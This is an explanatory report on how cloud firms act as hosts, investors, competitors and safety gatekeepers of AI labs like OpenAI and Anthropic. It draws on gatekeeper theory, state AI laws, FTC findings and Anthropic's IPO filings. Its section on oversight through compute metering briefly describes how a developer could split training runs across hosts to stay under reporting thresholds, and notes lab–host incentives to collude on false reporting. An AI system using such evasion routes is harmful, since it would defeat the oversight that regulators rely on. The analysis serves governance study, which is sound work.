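# Cloud firms as hosts, investors, competitors and safety gatekeepers of AI labs

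## The four roles and who holds them

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the three largest cloud firms, also called hyperscalers. Customers pay to use machines in these firms' data centres instead of buying their own. All three do a great deal of business with AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have the closest ties to them.

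A cloud firm may rent chips to an AI lab, resell the lab's models, own shares in the lab and sell competing models, all at once. It also decides which customers may use the lab's models through its cloud, and it can cut them off. Because of that power, the arrangement interests people who worry about dangerous AI as well as people who worry about monopoly. Safety oversight means checks on a lab's models and their users by someone who can detect danger and act on it. A company that runs the machines seems well placed to do both, but its financial interests may lead it to overlook trouble at a lab whose shares it owns, or to shut out a rival's customers and give safety as the reason.

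### From the training run to the customer

A lab makes a model by running an enormous calculation over text, images and computer code for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The result is a very large file of numbers, called the weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips on a huge scale, and not only from the cloud firms. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed contracts, shows the software company Oracle tied with Microsoft as the largest supplier, entirely because of one OpenAI deal. SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic, according to a Russian trade report, ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026).

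Once the model exists, the lab can sell it directly. The customer opens an account with OpenAI or Anthropic and sends prompts to the lab's own service. The lab runs the model, sees the traffic and can close the account. The lab usually rents the chips from a cloud firm, which has no dealings with the lab's customer.

The lab can also sell through a managed model service, a cloud product through which customers call a finished model. Amazon's is Bedrock, Microsoft's is Foundry, and Google's is the Model Garden, the catalogue in what was long known as Vertex AI. With these services, the cloud firm may take over most of the lab's job. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, operates all of Bedrock and processes customers' data inside its own security boundary, according to its guide for start-ups, *Build AI agents that scale*. AWS does not pass that data to Anthropic, the lab that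 trained Claude, according to its product page *Claude Platform*, so Anthropic ordinarily does not see what companies ask Claude through Bedrock.

Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes a newer arrangement, in which the customer signs in with AWS credentials and pays an AWS bill, but Anthropic operates the service. Anthropic sets the usage limits and processes the prompts, according to its documentation, *Claude Platform on AWS*, whereas AWS does both on Bedrock. For customer workspaces created since September 18, 2026, the service runs on AWS infrastructure, but Anthropic still operates it and Anthropic's own data terms still apply. AWS lists both companies as data processors and describes the platform as a third party's product. Anthropic made a similar service, which it runs and Google bills for, generally available on October 22, 2026, according to Digital Matters'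 *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). The older Claude option on Google Cloud remains available.

Finally, a lab can publish the weights for anyone to download, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in August 2025. A customer without enough chips then rents bare machines from a cloud firm (infrastructure as a service) and installs the model on them. The lab has no role after the download. The cloud firm knows the customer is renting chips, but would have to look inside the rented machines to learn what they are used for. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their best models, so customers mostly run other models this way.

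Sales through the three firms' marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the prospectus for the lab's stock-market listing that their share was about 44% between January and September 2026. A cloud firm therefore stands between the lab and the user for a large part of Anthropic's business, and how much that firm can see depends on which service the customer picked.

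### Four roles, four acts

A cloud firm is a host when it runs a lab's model, or when it rents computing to the lab or its customers. Google is a host when it supplies Anthropic with chips.

A cloud firm is an investor when it buys equity. Microsoft did so in November 2026, when it joined a private sale of Anthropic shares at the listing price. The shares may carry no vote, like those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the listing, describes the holders of that class of stock as mainly "strategic business partners".

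A cloud firm competes with an AI lab when it sells its own models to the same buyers. Amazon, for example, offers its Nova models in the Bedrock catalogue alongside Claude, which is made by Anthropic, a company Amazon partly owns.

A cloud firm is a safety gatekeeper when it can prevent misuse or an unsafe release by refusing or withdrawing a service. For example, it could suspend the account of a customer who is using a model to write malware. It can also limit who gets access in the first place. In August 2026 Amazon announced that two OpenAI models for cybersecurity work were available on Bedrock to "eligible customers", who must enrol through OpenAI or their AWS account team. The European Union's Digital Markets Act uses "gatekeeper" in a different sense, for very large platforms that it obliges to treat dependent businesses fairly. The two meanings are nearly opposite, since the Act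 often requires platforms to let others in, while a safety gatekeeper is useful because it can keep them out.

Competition authorities noticed the overlap of roles early. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of the partnerships and asked what advantages a cloud firm might draw from its "triple position as an investor, intermediary, and market participant". Anthropic gave a similar list in its prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes: Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". They are customers because they use the labs' models in their own work. For instance, AWS's security teams use both of the OpenAI cybersecurity models. Neither list includes the power to shut out a dangerous user, which is natural in a competition study and a list of commercial conflicts. The best-documented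 accounts of these relationships were therefore not written with safety in mind.

### The pairs in late 2026

The FTC's staff studied three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Less than two years later, all three cloud firms do business with both labs.

Most of the change on OpenAI's side came within six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement to let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft remained OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and its Azure cloud would get OpenAI's products first in most cases. The next day, Amazon opened a limited preview of OpenAI's frontier models (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)*, 2026). By September 8, OpenAI's then most capable model was generally available through Amazon (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6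 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Google followed on October 21 with a deal to sell OpenAI's models alongside its own Gemini (Fried, *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, 2026).

In late 2026 the pairs stood as follows.

| Cloud firm and lab | Host: rents the lab computing | Host: sells the lab's models | Investor | Competitor | Safety gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
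| Microsoft–OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (MAI models) | Yes |
| Amazon–Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (Nova) | Yes |
| Google–Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (Gemini) | Yes |
| Microsoft–Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (MAI models) | Yes |
| Amazon–OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (Nova) | Yes |
| Google–OpenAI | Yes | Private preview from October 21 | No known stake | Yes (Gemini) | Yes, over preview customers |

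The evidence is firmest for Anthropic, which had to describe its partners to investors under securities law. OpenAI has made no such filing, so its rows are based on announcements and press reports. Microsoft calls itself a "major shareholder" in OpenAI and still hosts the lab, which brought in about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 30, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). In March, *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) described Amazon's new stake in OpenAI as a purchase in stages, most of it conditional. Amazon had paid in full by the end of July, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

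Google's tie to OpenAI is the loosest of the six. Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had a deal with Google Cloud before April. But Google is not among the large corporate shareholders Siegler counted in March, and the October agreement, as Fried describes it, covers sales, not shares. General availability was then due "in the coming weeks".

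A "yes" in the last column means that the cloud firm controls an account or service that a customer of the lab depends on. It does not mean that the firm has ever used that control for safety, or that it looks for misuse. The degree of control also varies. Amazon runs the whole service when a customer calls Claude through Bedrock, but controls only login and billing when the customer uses the Claude Platform. Digital Matters points out that neither OpenAI nor Google has said who operates the service day to day for OpenAI models on Google Cloud.

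Five of the six pairs combine all four roles, which makes the effect of the combination hard to isolate. The natural test would compare a host that owns shares in a lab with a host that owns none, to see which polices the lab's models more strictly. Google and OpenAI are the only pair here in which the host owns no shares in the lab, and Google began offering OpenAI's models only in October. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from particular contracts, cases and incidents.

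### Oversight of what?

"Oversight" covers at least three different things in this setting, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

One decision a cloud firm could gate is a lab's choice to train or release a model. The firm has some advance notice, because a lab has to order chips long before it uses them. One cloud partner quoted by the FTC likened what it learned from a lab to a "multi-year crystal ball" for AI's computing needs. The FTC's staff found that partners could also get access to the models and the methods used to develop them. But a cloud firm can know that a large training run is coming without knowing whether the resulting model will be dangerous. Its possible responses are also drastic. It could withhold chips or decline to offer the finished model in its catalogue, and either would mean acting against a large customer that it probably also owns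 part of.

Policing customers is a more ordinary problem, closer to what banks and web hosts already deal with. The accounts are many and mostly small, and closing one costs the cloud firm little. Who can see the prompts matters most, and that varies by route. The lab can see them when it sells directly, and AWS can on Bedrock, but quite possibly nobody can when the customer runs downloaded weights on a rented machine. The same can be true of a managed service. Amazon says the two cybersecurity models on Bedrock are "designed so that no one can access customer prompts or outputs". With such a product, nearly all the protection has to come from choosing customers well and from safeguards inside the model. Even if a cloud firm catches a thousand fraudsters in a year, that doesn't show it would stand up to a lab over a release.

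Cloud firms also host their own models. Google trains Gemini, runs it in its own data centres and sells it through its own catalogue, so no outside host can refuse it. Only a government or an outside evaluator can check that work independently. A cloud firm's treatment of its own models is also the obvious standard for judging how it treats everyone else's. The FTC's staff left open the question of how cloud firms might steer customers towards their own models and away from their partners' models. Amazon could do so, for example, by applying a safety rule to Claude on Bedrock but not to its own Nova models.

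### Where the state laws put the duty

American states have begun to regulate this field and have put the main duties on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, have heavier duties and must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue threshold and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier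 AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

These duties fall on companies that train and release large models, including cloud firms that develop their own, as Google does with Gemini. Renting out chips, reselling another company's model or holding shares in a lab does not by itself bring a cloud firm under the laws. The statutes therefore leave a host free to monitor its customers closely or hardly at all.

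The laws may still affect hosts indirectly. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Those weights are often stored on a cloud firm's machines, so a lab can hardly keep its promise without getting matching promises from its host. But the host would make those promises in its contract with the lab, and the state has no direct claim on the host.

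In 2024, California's legislature tried to regulate hosts directly by passing SB 1047. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers renting enough computing power to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and legislators left the duty on computing providers out of SB 53 a year later.

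## Theory: when a cloud firm would police a lab well

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) shared its central idea with the bill that Newsom vetoed that year. It proposed that governments use the companies that rent out AI computing as intermediaries, as they already use banks and airlines. Banks verify identities and report suspicious transfers, and airlines check who is flying and turn some people away. The job is easier in computing because few companies own enough chips to train a leading model, each of them typically serves several developers, and the customers worth watching stand out by the size of their orders.

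The paper assigns four functions to a host.

| Function | What the host would do | Feasibility, as the authors judged it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect a lab's weights and data from theft | Good enough against opportunists, not against expert, well-funded attackers |
| Record keeping | Keep data on who used how much computing | High; hosts already do much of this for billing |
| Verification | Check who the customer is and what kind of computation it runs | Likely for identity and for the type and size of a job; not for its code or data |
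| Enforcement | Refuse, slow or end the service | High for a whole account; not yet for a particular model |

A host can cut off a customer who rents machines far more easily than it can identify a dangerous model among that customer's programs. The paper does not cover managed model services, where a host can often see more. Its argument applies mainly to labs and to customers who rent machines in bulk.

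### What the meter shows

A host knows how many chips a customer rented, of what kind, and for how long, because it needs this information to send a bill. Multiplying the chips' combined top speed by the hours and a likely rate of use gives a rough upper limit on the computing the customer can have done, and the host doesn't have to read any code or data to work it out. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations, the figure in California's SB 53, takes about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Few customers rent on that scale, so the host can use its invoices alone to draw up a shortlist of those that might be training such a model.

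Power draw and network traffic further narrow down what a customer is running. A large training run keeps its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, moves data between machines in regular patterns and exchanges little data with the internet. Researchers trained software on such measurements, and it distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that the figure would hold in a working data centre, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if errors lead a cloud firm to report innocent companies to a regulator.

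A cloud firm cannot tell from metered usage which data went into a model or whether the lab ran a safety test it had promised. Confidential computing, which runs code in a sealed area of some chips, could let a lab prove such facts without exposing its code. Nobody had fully validated it for this purpose in 2024, and the seal also prevents the cloud firm from seeing what runs inside.

All this works best for training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes extending the count to the use of finished models, so that a cloud firm would report a customer who used far more computing to run a model than was used to train it. But use is harder to watch than training. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that training customers are large and easy to identify, whereas a model in service receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. Someone searching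 software for security holes might run a model very hard, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether this would look unusual to a cloud firm whose other customers run models just as hard for ordinary reasons.

### Kraakman's conditions

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, set out a general test for when the law should penalise people who did not commit some misconduct but could have prevented it. He was thinking of the accountants and lawyers of fraudulent companies. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four criteria and applies them to the internet. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers must fail to deter it. Second, the gatekeepers must lack sufficient reason of their own to step in. Third, they must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless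 of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". Fourth, the law must be able to induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

How well a cloud firm would police a lab depends on whether it can detect the danger, whether it can stop it, and whether it has enough incentive to do either. It can detect only some of the danger, as the meter shows. It can easily block one account, but the banned customer can open another with a competitor.

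Kraakman treats a missing private incentive as a reason for the law to step in, so a cloud firm with bad incentives may still make a good gatekeeper if it has a legal duty to police labs. The state laws impose no such duty on hosts, which for now leaves policing dependent on the firms' own incentives.

Kraakman also distinguished kinds of gatekeeper. A whistleblower alerts the authorities. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, such as a name on a sanctions list. A chaperone has a long, close relationship with a client and can watch and influence its conduct. A firm that rents out bare machines can be a bouncer, but it would have to be a chaperone to judge whether a lab is about to release something dangerous. The cloud firms that know a lab well enough to do that are the ones that have invested the most in it.

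Gatekeeping harms people who did nothing wrong. Carlos Cortés, of Palermo University in Argentina, used Kraakman's test to argue against the policing of online piracy. He said that pirates are the first to move to other channels, lawful users lose out, and start-ups struggle to pay for compliance that Google can easily afford. Heim and colleagues concede that new duties could similarly strengthen the largest cloud firms against small ones.

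*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, raises a more basic objection. Gatekeeper liability makes sense only if it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than alternatives such as holding the wrongdoers themselves liable, and that is very hard to establish. The objection has force for labs, because they are few, rich and easy to find, and SB 53 already regulates them directly. Heim and colleagues would reply that such laws depend on what labs report about themselves, and that labs have growing reasons to obscure it. The objection is much weaker for labs' customers. A fraudster with a stolen credit card is hard to sue, and the company that runs the account may be the only one able to stop him in time.

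### What each role rewards

A host has financial reasons to be lenient. It earns a margin on the computing that a customer uses and a fee when it resells a lab's model, and both stop when the customer's account closes. If the host also owns shares in the lab, it loses a little more, because the lab's revenue supports the value of those shares. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a similar incentive at the level of the whole lab, where a cloud firm buys equity, the lab spends the money on that firm's computing, and the firm profits as both investor and supplier.

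A shareholder that expects to keep its stake for years has reason to fear a catastrophe that ruins the lab, so it might press for caution when a cloud firm that only hosts the lab would not. But a shareholder can lose no more than its stake, and the public could lose far more. Harms that fall on strangers and that nobody traces back to the lab don't affect the share price.

Competition has the opposite effect, at least on how the host treats the lab. If the host sells its own model, some of the customers it ejects may come back to buy that model, which earns the host more profit per dollar. For the same reason, the host has a strong incentive to be lenient with its own model's customers.

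The remaining incentives, reputation and liability, do reward care. A cloud firm that serves banks and governments could lose much more from a scandal than it earns from one bad account. But a failure harms the firm's reputation only if outsiders discover it, and misuse inside a private cloud account can stay hidden for ever. The record in other industries isn't encouraging either. Credit rating agencies depended on their reputations and still misjudged the securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. *Intermediaries Revisited* gives this example and notes repeated allegations of laxity and self-dealing against even the most established certifiers.

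The best-known argument for hosts as overseers, by Heim and colleagues, makes an exception for the hosts that matter most here, those that are the same firm as the lab or its close partner. They write that such pairs have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both profit from rapid progress. Their examples were Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. For these cases they suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, rules to keep hosts independent of their customers, and perhaps antitrust limits on the partnerships.

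### A million-dollar customer

In a hypothetical case, a cloud firm suspects misuse by a customer who spends $1 million a year on a lab's model through the firm. Closing the account would cost the firm $240,000: $160,000 in resale fees, $50,000 in margin on the computing and $30,000 in the value of its shares in the lab.

Now suppose the cloud firm sells a rival model at a 60% margin, and a share *d* of the customer's spending moves to it after the ban. The firm gains $600,000 × *d*. The ban is profitable when that gain exceeds $240,000, which happens when *d* is above 0.4. If 70% of the spending moves, the firm is $180,000 better off for banning the customer, even if the suspicion was groundless, whereas it is $180,000 worse off if only 10% moves.

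| The host's position | Loss from the ban | Share of spending that must move for the ban to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Resells the lab's model, owns shares, has a rival model | $240,000 | More than 40% |
| Resells the lab's model, no shares, has a rival model | $210,000 | More than 35% |
| Resells the lab's model, owns shares, no rival model | $240,000 | Never pays |
| All roles, and the ban covers the host's own model too | At least $240,000 | Never pays |

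Banning a dangerous customer can pay once the firm counts the damage that customer might do to it. Suppose a serious incident would cost the firm $12 million in lawsuits and lost business. If the firm has no rival model to sell, a ban loses it $240,000, which is 2% of $12 million, so it should ban the customer when the chance of an incident is above 2%. If it has a rival model that would recapture 30% of the spending, the net loss from a ban falls to $60,000 and the threshold falls to 0.5%. If the customer spends the same $1 million on the firm's own model and would leave altogether if banned, the loss is $600,000 and the threshold rises to 5%.

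So the same firm, facing the same danger, tolerates ten times as much risk from its own model's customer as from the lab's. Neither threshold is necessarily right for the public. If an incident would do $100 million of damage to other people, even a 0.5% risk is large, and a host that ejects the lab's customers early out of self-interest does some unintended good. Commercial rivalry can therefore offset the leniency that fees and shares encourage, but only toward the lab's customers.

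The host's motive is therefore easiest to judge by whether the ban also covers its own model. A firm that bans the customer from everything gives up at least $240,000 and recovers none of it, which is hard to explain except by real concern about the danger or its consequences. A firm that bans the customer from the lab's model and then takes the order itself may also be sincere, but it has a $600,000 incentive to impose the ban even if it sees no danger.

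The test has to compare models of similar ability, because a ban limited to the lab's model may be sensible if the host's model is too weak to write working malware. The test is also less informative in a line of business where the host's model has hardly any customers, because the host could extend the ban to its own model and lose nothing.

### Foreclosure and hold-up

When a platform denies a rival an input or a route to customers, or makes it costlier, economists call it foreclosure. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, modelled a company that supplies an AI model to app makers while selling an app of its own. It decides how good a service to give the others, and it serves them worse than itself when

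α × *m* × *S* × [(1 − *S*) + *s*] > *p* × ρ × η / *q*.

The left side is the company's gain from taking rivals' customers. It grows with α, the part of an app's quality that depends on the supplied model, and with *m*, the company's profit margin on its own app. *S* is that app's market share and *s* is the share of each rival. The right side is the income the company loses when rivals leave, where *p* is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a rival uses the service, η is how sharply that chance responds to quality, and *q* is the quality supplied. A cloud firm that resells a lab's model is in a comparable position. The worked example is a crude version of the same comparison, with $600,000 × *d* on one side and $240,000 on the other.

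In the model, slower answers, tighter usage limits or a missing feature are enough, and the host doesn't have to refuse outright. By the same logic, a safety filter that blocks more of the lab's harmless traffic than of the host's own would also be enough, and outsiders would find that very hard to prove. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists other things a cloud owner can do: reserve scarce chips, hand out credits and build its own model into software that people already use.

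Besanson's ranking of actual companies deserves less weight than his reasoning. He set many of the values by judgment and calls the result a risk mapping, not a measurement. He also treated Microsoft as having no model of its own, but *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Microsoft offers its MAI models to developers through outside platforms.

Hold-up is similar to foreclosure but slower. A company offers generous terms until its partner has built its business around them, then worsens them. Besanson calls this "open early, closed late". Suppose that a lab could earn $500 million a year with another host but would have to spend $100 million to move. Its present host can worsen its terms until the lab earns just over $400 million, and the lab will still stay.

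A lab's dependence on its host can both help and hurt safety. A lab that can't easily leave has to listen when its host asks for another month of testing. It also has to listen when the host asks for a bigger fee, and it may come to suspect that requests for testing are commercial too. Motives are hard to infer even with data on the service. In spring 2026, developers complained that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that the lab had moved its chips to newer projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that the episode fits his "closed late" pattern and an ordinary shortage of capacity equally well.

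He does propose three tests for telling a real safety restriction from a commercial one, written for companies that reserve their strongest models for chosen customers. The company should publish its reason in advance, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, including competitors, and say what would end the restriction. He says Anthropic met all three in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to about a dozen partners, including Google and Microsoft. The same tests would suit a cloud firm that wants to restrict a lab's model on its platform. They are a useful addition to checking whether the ban also covers the firm's own model, because they can expose a pretext even when the firm has no comparable model.

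### Owning a piece of the rival

Owning part of the lab weakens a cloud firm's motive to foreclose. In the worked example, the share of spending that had to move for foreclosure to be profitable rose from 35% to 40%, because the firm would bear part of the lab's losses. A company that owns part of its rival competes with it less hard, which economists call a softening of competition. The effect can be stronger when several competitors own parts of the same supplier. *Passive Vertical Integration and Strategic Delegation* models sellers that buy shares in their supplier without gaining control. In the model, their customers pay higher prices, and more so if several sellers do it. If a seller takes control of the supplier instead, prices fall.

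All three cloud firms own shares in Anthropic and sell its models. This softens competition, which gives each firm less reason to invent safety objections to Claude. It also gives each less reason to complain if another host polices Claude's users badly, since all three have an interest in the revenue.

Theory does not settle whether partial ownership makes a cloud firm police a lab better or worse overall. Hunold and Werner (2025), in *Foreclosure and Profit Shifting With Partial Vertical Ownership*, found that a part-owner's incentive to foreclose can be higher than, equal to or lower than that of a firm that owns the whole target. A part-owner bears only a fraction of the target's losses, so it can profit from harming the target if it has real influence over the target's decisions. Much depends on how well the law protects the other shareholders. Levy, Spiegel and Gilo (2018), in *Partial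 Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure*, showed that whether it is profitable to buy a stake and then shut out rivals also depends on who owned the target before and how the target is governed. Non-voting shares limit a cloud firm's influence through the board, but a firm that supplies the lab's chips has other ways to influence it.

### Several hosts

A lab's obvious defence against hold-up is to use more than one host. Besanson expects this to weaken foreclosure too, because as software for switching between AI suppliers improves, degrading the service mostly drives customers away. In the worked example, a banned customer who can buy the same lab's model from another cloud has little reason to accept the first firm's substitute. If *d* falls to 0.1, the ban brings in $60,000, but the host still loses $210,000 in fees and margin. The shares hold their value because the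 lab keeps its sale.

Unfortunately, a customer whom the host banned for good reason can also sign up elsewhere, and the first host has then paid $210,000 only to move the problem to another host. A lab can also switch hosts when its current one objects to a release. This is Kraakman's point about market alternatives, and it applies to honest and dishonest gatekeepers alike.

Each host also sees less when a lab uses several. If a lab trains a model with one cloud firm, refines it with another and sells it through three, none of them can add up the total computing or see more than part of the misuse. Heim and colleagues worry that a developer could deliberately split a training run among hosts to stay under a reporting threshold, as money launderers split deposits. They think this would be difficult because the next generation of models usually needs about ten times the computing of the last.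 If the threshold were just above today's models, an evader would need more than ten hosts, and few companies have the capacity. This is a fair answer about secret training, but it doesn't address a lab that uses three hosts openly or a customer who spreads suspicious requests over several accounts.

Heim and colleagues recommend a secure way for hosts to pool what they know. They add that it would have to protect commercial secrets and comply with antitrust law, which is a major constraint when the hosts are one another's main competitors.

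### How much choice the labs have

How much this matters depends on how easily labs and customers can leave. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts the three cloud firms' combined share of the cloud market at 63%. The usual measure of concentration squares each company's percentage share and adds the results. It comes to 1,410 for the cloud and about 490 for the developers of leading models, both below the 1,800 at which American regulators call a market highly concentrated. On those figures, a lab that falls out with one host can move to another. But general cloud sales are a poor guide to who has spare AI chips, and a lab that needs tens of thousands of them this year has fewer hosts to choose from.

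*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) contains the counterargument. Several models may all depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distributor, so a few firms can control a market that looks varied. Customers who have fitted their data, security procedures and staff training to one cloud find it expensive to leave, even when a competitor sells the same model. This lock-in would make hosts more effective overseers, because their bans would be hard to escape, but it also raises the risk of foreclosure.

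Downloadable models also weaken cloud firms' control. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, according to the chokepoints study, which cautions that the figure covers only one platform. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that such models make control through cloud firms partly obsolete, since people can run them in many places. Large-scale users will still tend to rent machines, but they will tend to choose bare ones, which let the host see the least of what they are doing.

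Defenders of host oversight have a good answer to most of these doubts: who else would do it? A self-interested cloud firm that catches half of the dangerous customers is better than a regulator that learns about them afterwards, and an auditor could check whether the firm applies a double standard to its own model. The critics' best reply is more about power than competence. *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of companies that regulators enlist to inspect and punish other companies, warns that a badly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". If hosts shared their records and honoured one another's bans, customers could no longer evade oversight by using another host, but three companies could then decide whether a lab stayed in business. Heim and colleagues accept that hosts would need watching too, and propose that governments spot-check and perhaps license them,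 with an appeal process for developers.

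## What contracts and financial filings show about leverage

A cloud firm has leverage over a lab if it can make the lab do something the lab would rather not do. Its leverage depends largely on contracts the companies keep private, but two legal processes have made parts of them public. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to hand over their partnership agreements, and in October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

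### What the FTC's orders produced

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC demand documents and written answers from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing. The agency sent these orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, which supplied material until September 2024. FTC staff reported their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Using press reports, they calculated that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and that Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

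In several partnerships, the cloud firms received a share of the lab's revenue as well as equity for this money. According to press reports that the staff cite, this included revenue from the lab's direct sales. A cloud firm with such a deal earns money from customers whose prompts it never sees. It also loses a little money whenever it steers a customer from the lab's model to its own, so its motive for foreclosure is slightly weaker.

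Much of the cloud firms' investment came back to them as orders. Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, and the Google commitment was more than Google had invested by then. The staff call this "circular spending". One cloud firm wrote in an internal document that it would recover the cost of its machines even if the lab ran out of money, because it could rent them to others or use them itself. The lab had no similar protection. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's Azure cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

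The staff found that the partnerships gave the cloud firms varying rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. At least one partnership let the cloud firm's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud firm advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024. When it gave up the seat, a company spokesperson said that the two would keep meeting regularly, partly to ensure "stronger collaboration across safety and security".

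Some labs also accepted limits on how they sold their models. One cloud firm wanted "parity", meaning it would get each model and update at the same time as the lab's own customers, with the same features and comparable prices. At least one agreement effectively barred the lab from releasing a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. This could hinder a cautious release, since a lab unsure about a model might want to run it for a few weeks only on its own service, where it can read the traffic and close accounts. Under a parity clause, it must either give the model to the partner's customers on the same day or hold it back from everyone.

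### What the hosts learned, and what the FTC blacked out

The cloud firms learned a lot about the labs. At least one saw its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue. At least one planned to train its own models on output from its partner's models. Some companies placed employees inside each other's teams, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud firm described its partnership as a bridge until its own models were competitive.

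This access could have supported safety oversight. A firm that knows a leading model's specifications and how the lab tests it, and that has engineers on the lab's premises, could run its own tests for dangerous abilities, unlike a host that sees only power use and billing. But the staff quote the companies only on commercial uses of the access, such as learning to build models, planning data centres and designing chips.

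It is hard to tell how common any of these terms were. The law required the staff to protect trade secrets, so they repeatedly wrote "at least one partnership" without naming it and redacted parts of the quotations. For example, they report that one agreement gave the cloud firm input on something, but they redacted what it was. It could be the choice of chips or the decision to release a model. Readers also cannot tell whether only Microsoft held a particular right over OpenAI or all three cloud firms had negotiated the same right, and the two cases would have different implications.

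Two of the agency's commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, supported publishing the study's facts but dissented from its chapter on possible harms to competition (Holyoak, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*). Holyoak also proposed asking in future whether contracts between these companies contain "design requirements" that reshape consumer products in ways that restrict free speech. Of all the questions the agency raised, this one comes closest to covering safety terms, but she raised it because she feared censorship. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days after the statement, so a cloud firm that wrote rules about a model's behaviour into a lab's contract had reason to expect suspicion from its regulator.

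### How much of Anthropic's revenue passes through the clouds

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 and 10. It priced its shares at $83 on November 18 and filed a final prospectus the next morning, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The shares began trading on Nasdaq that day and closed just above $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

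The filings trace how quickly Anthropic came to rely on cloud firms to sell its models.

| Period | Share of Anthropic's revenue from sales through cloud firms |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | 47% |
| January to June 2026 | 48% |
| January to September 2026 | About 44% |

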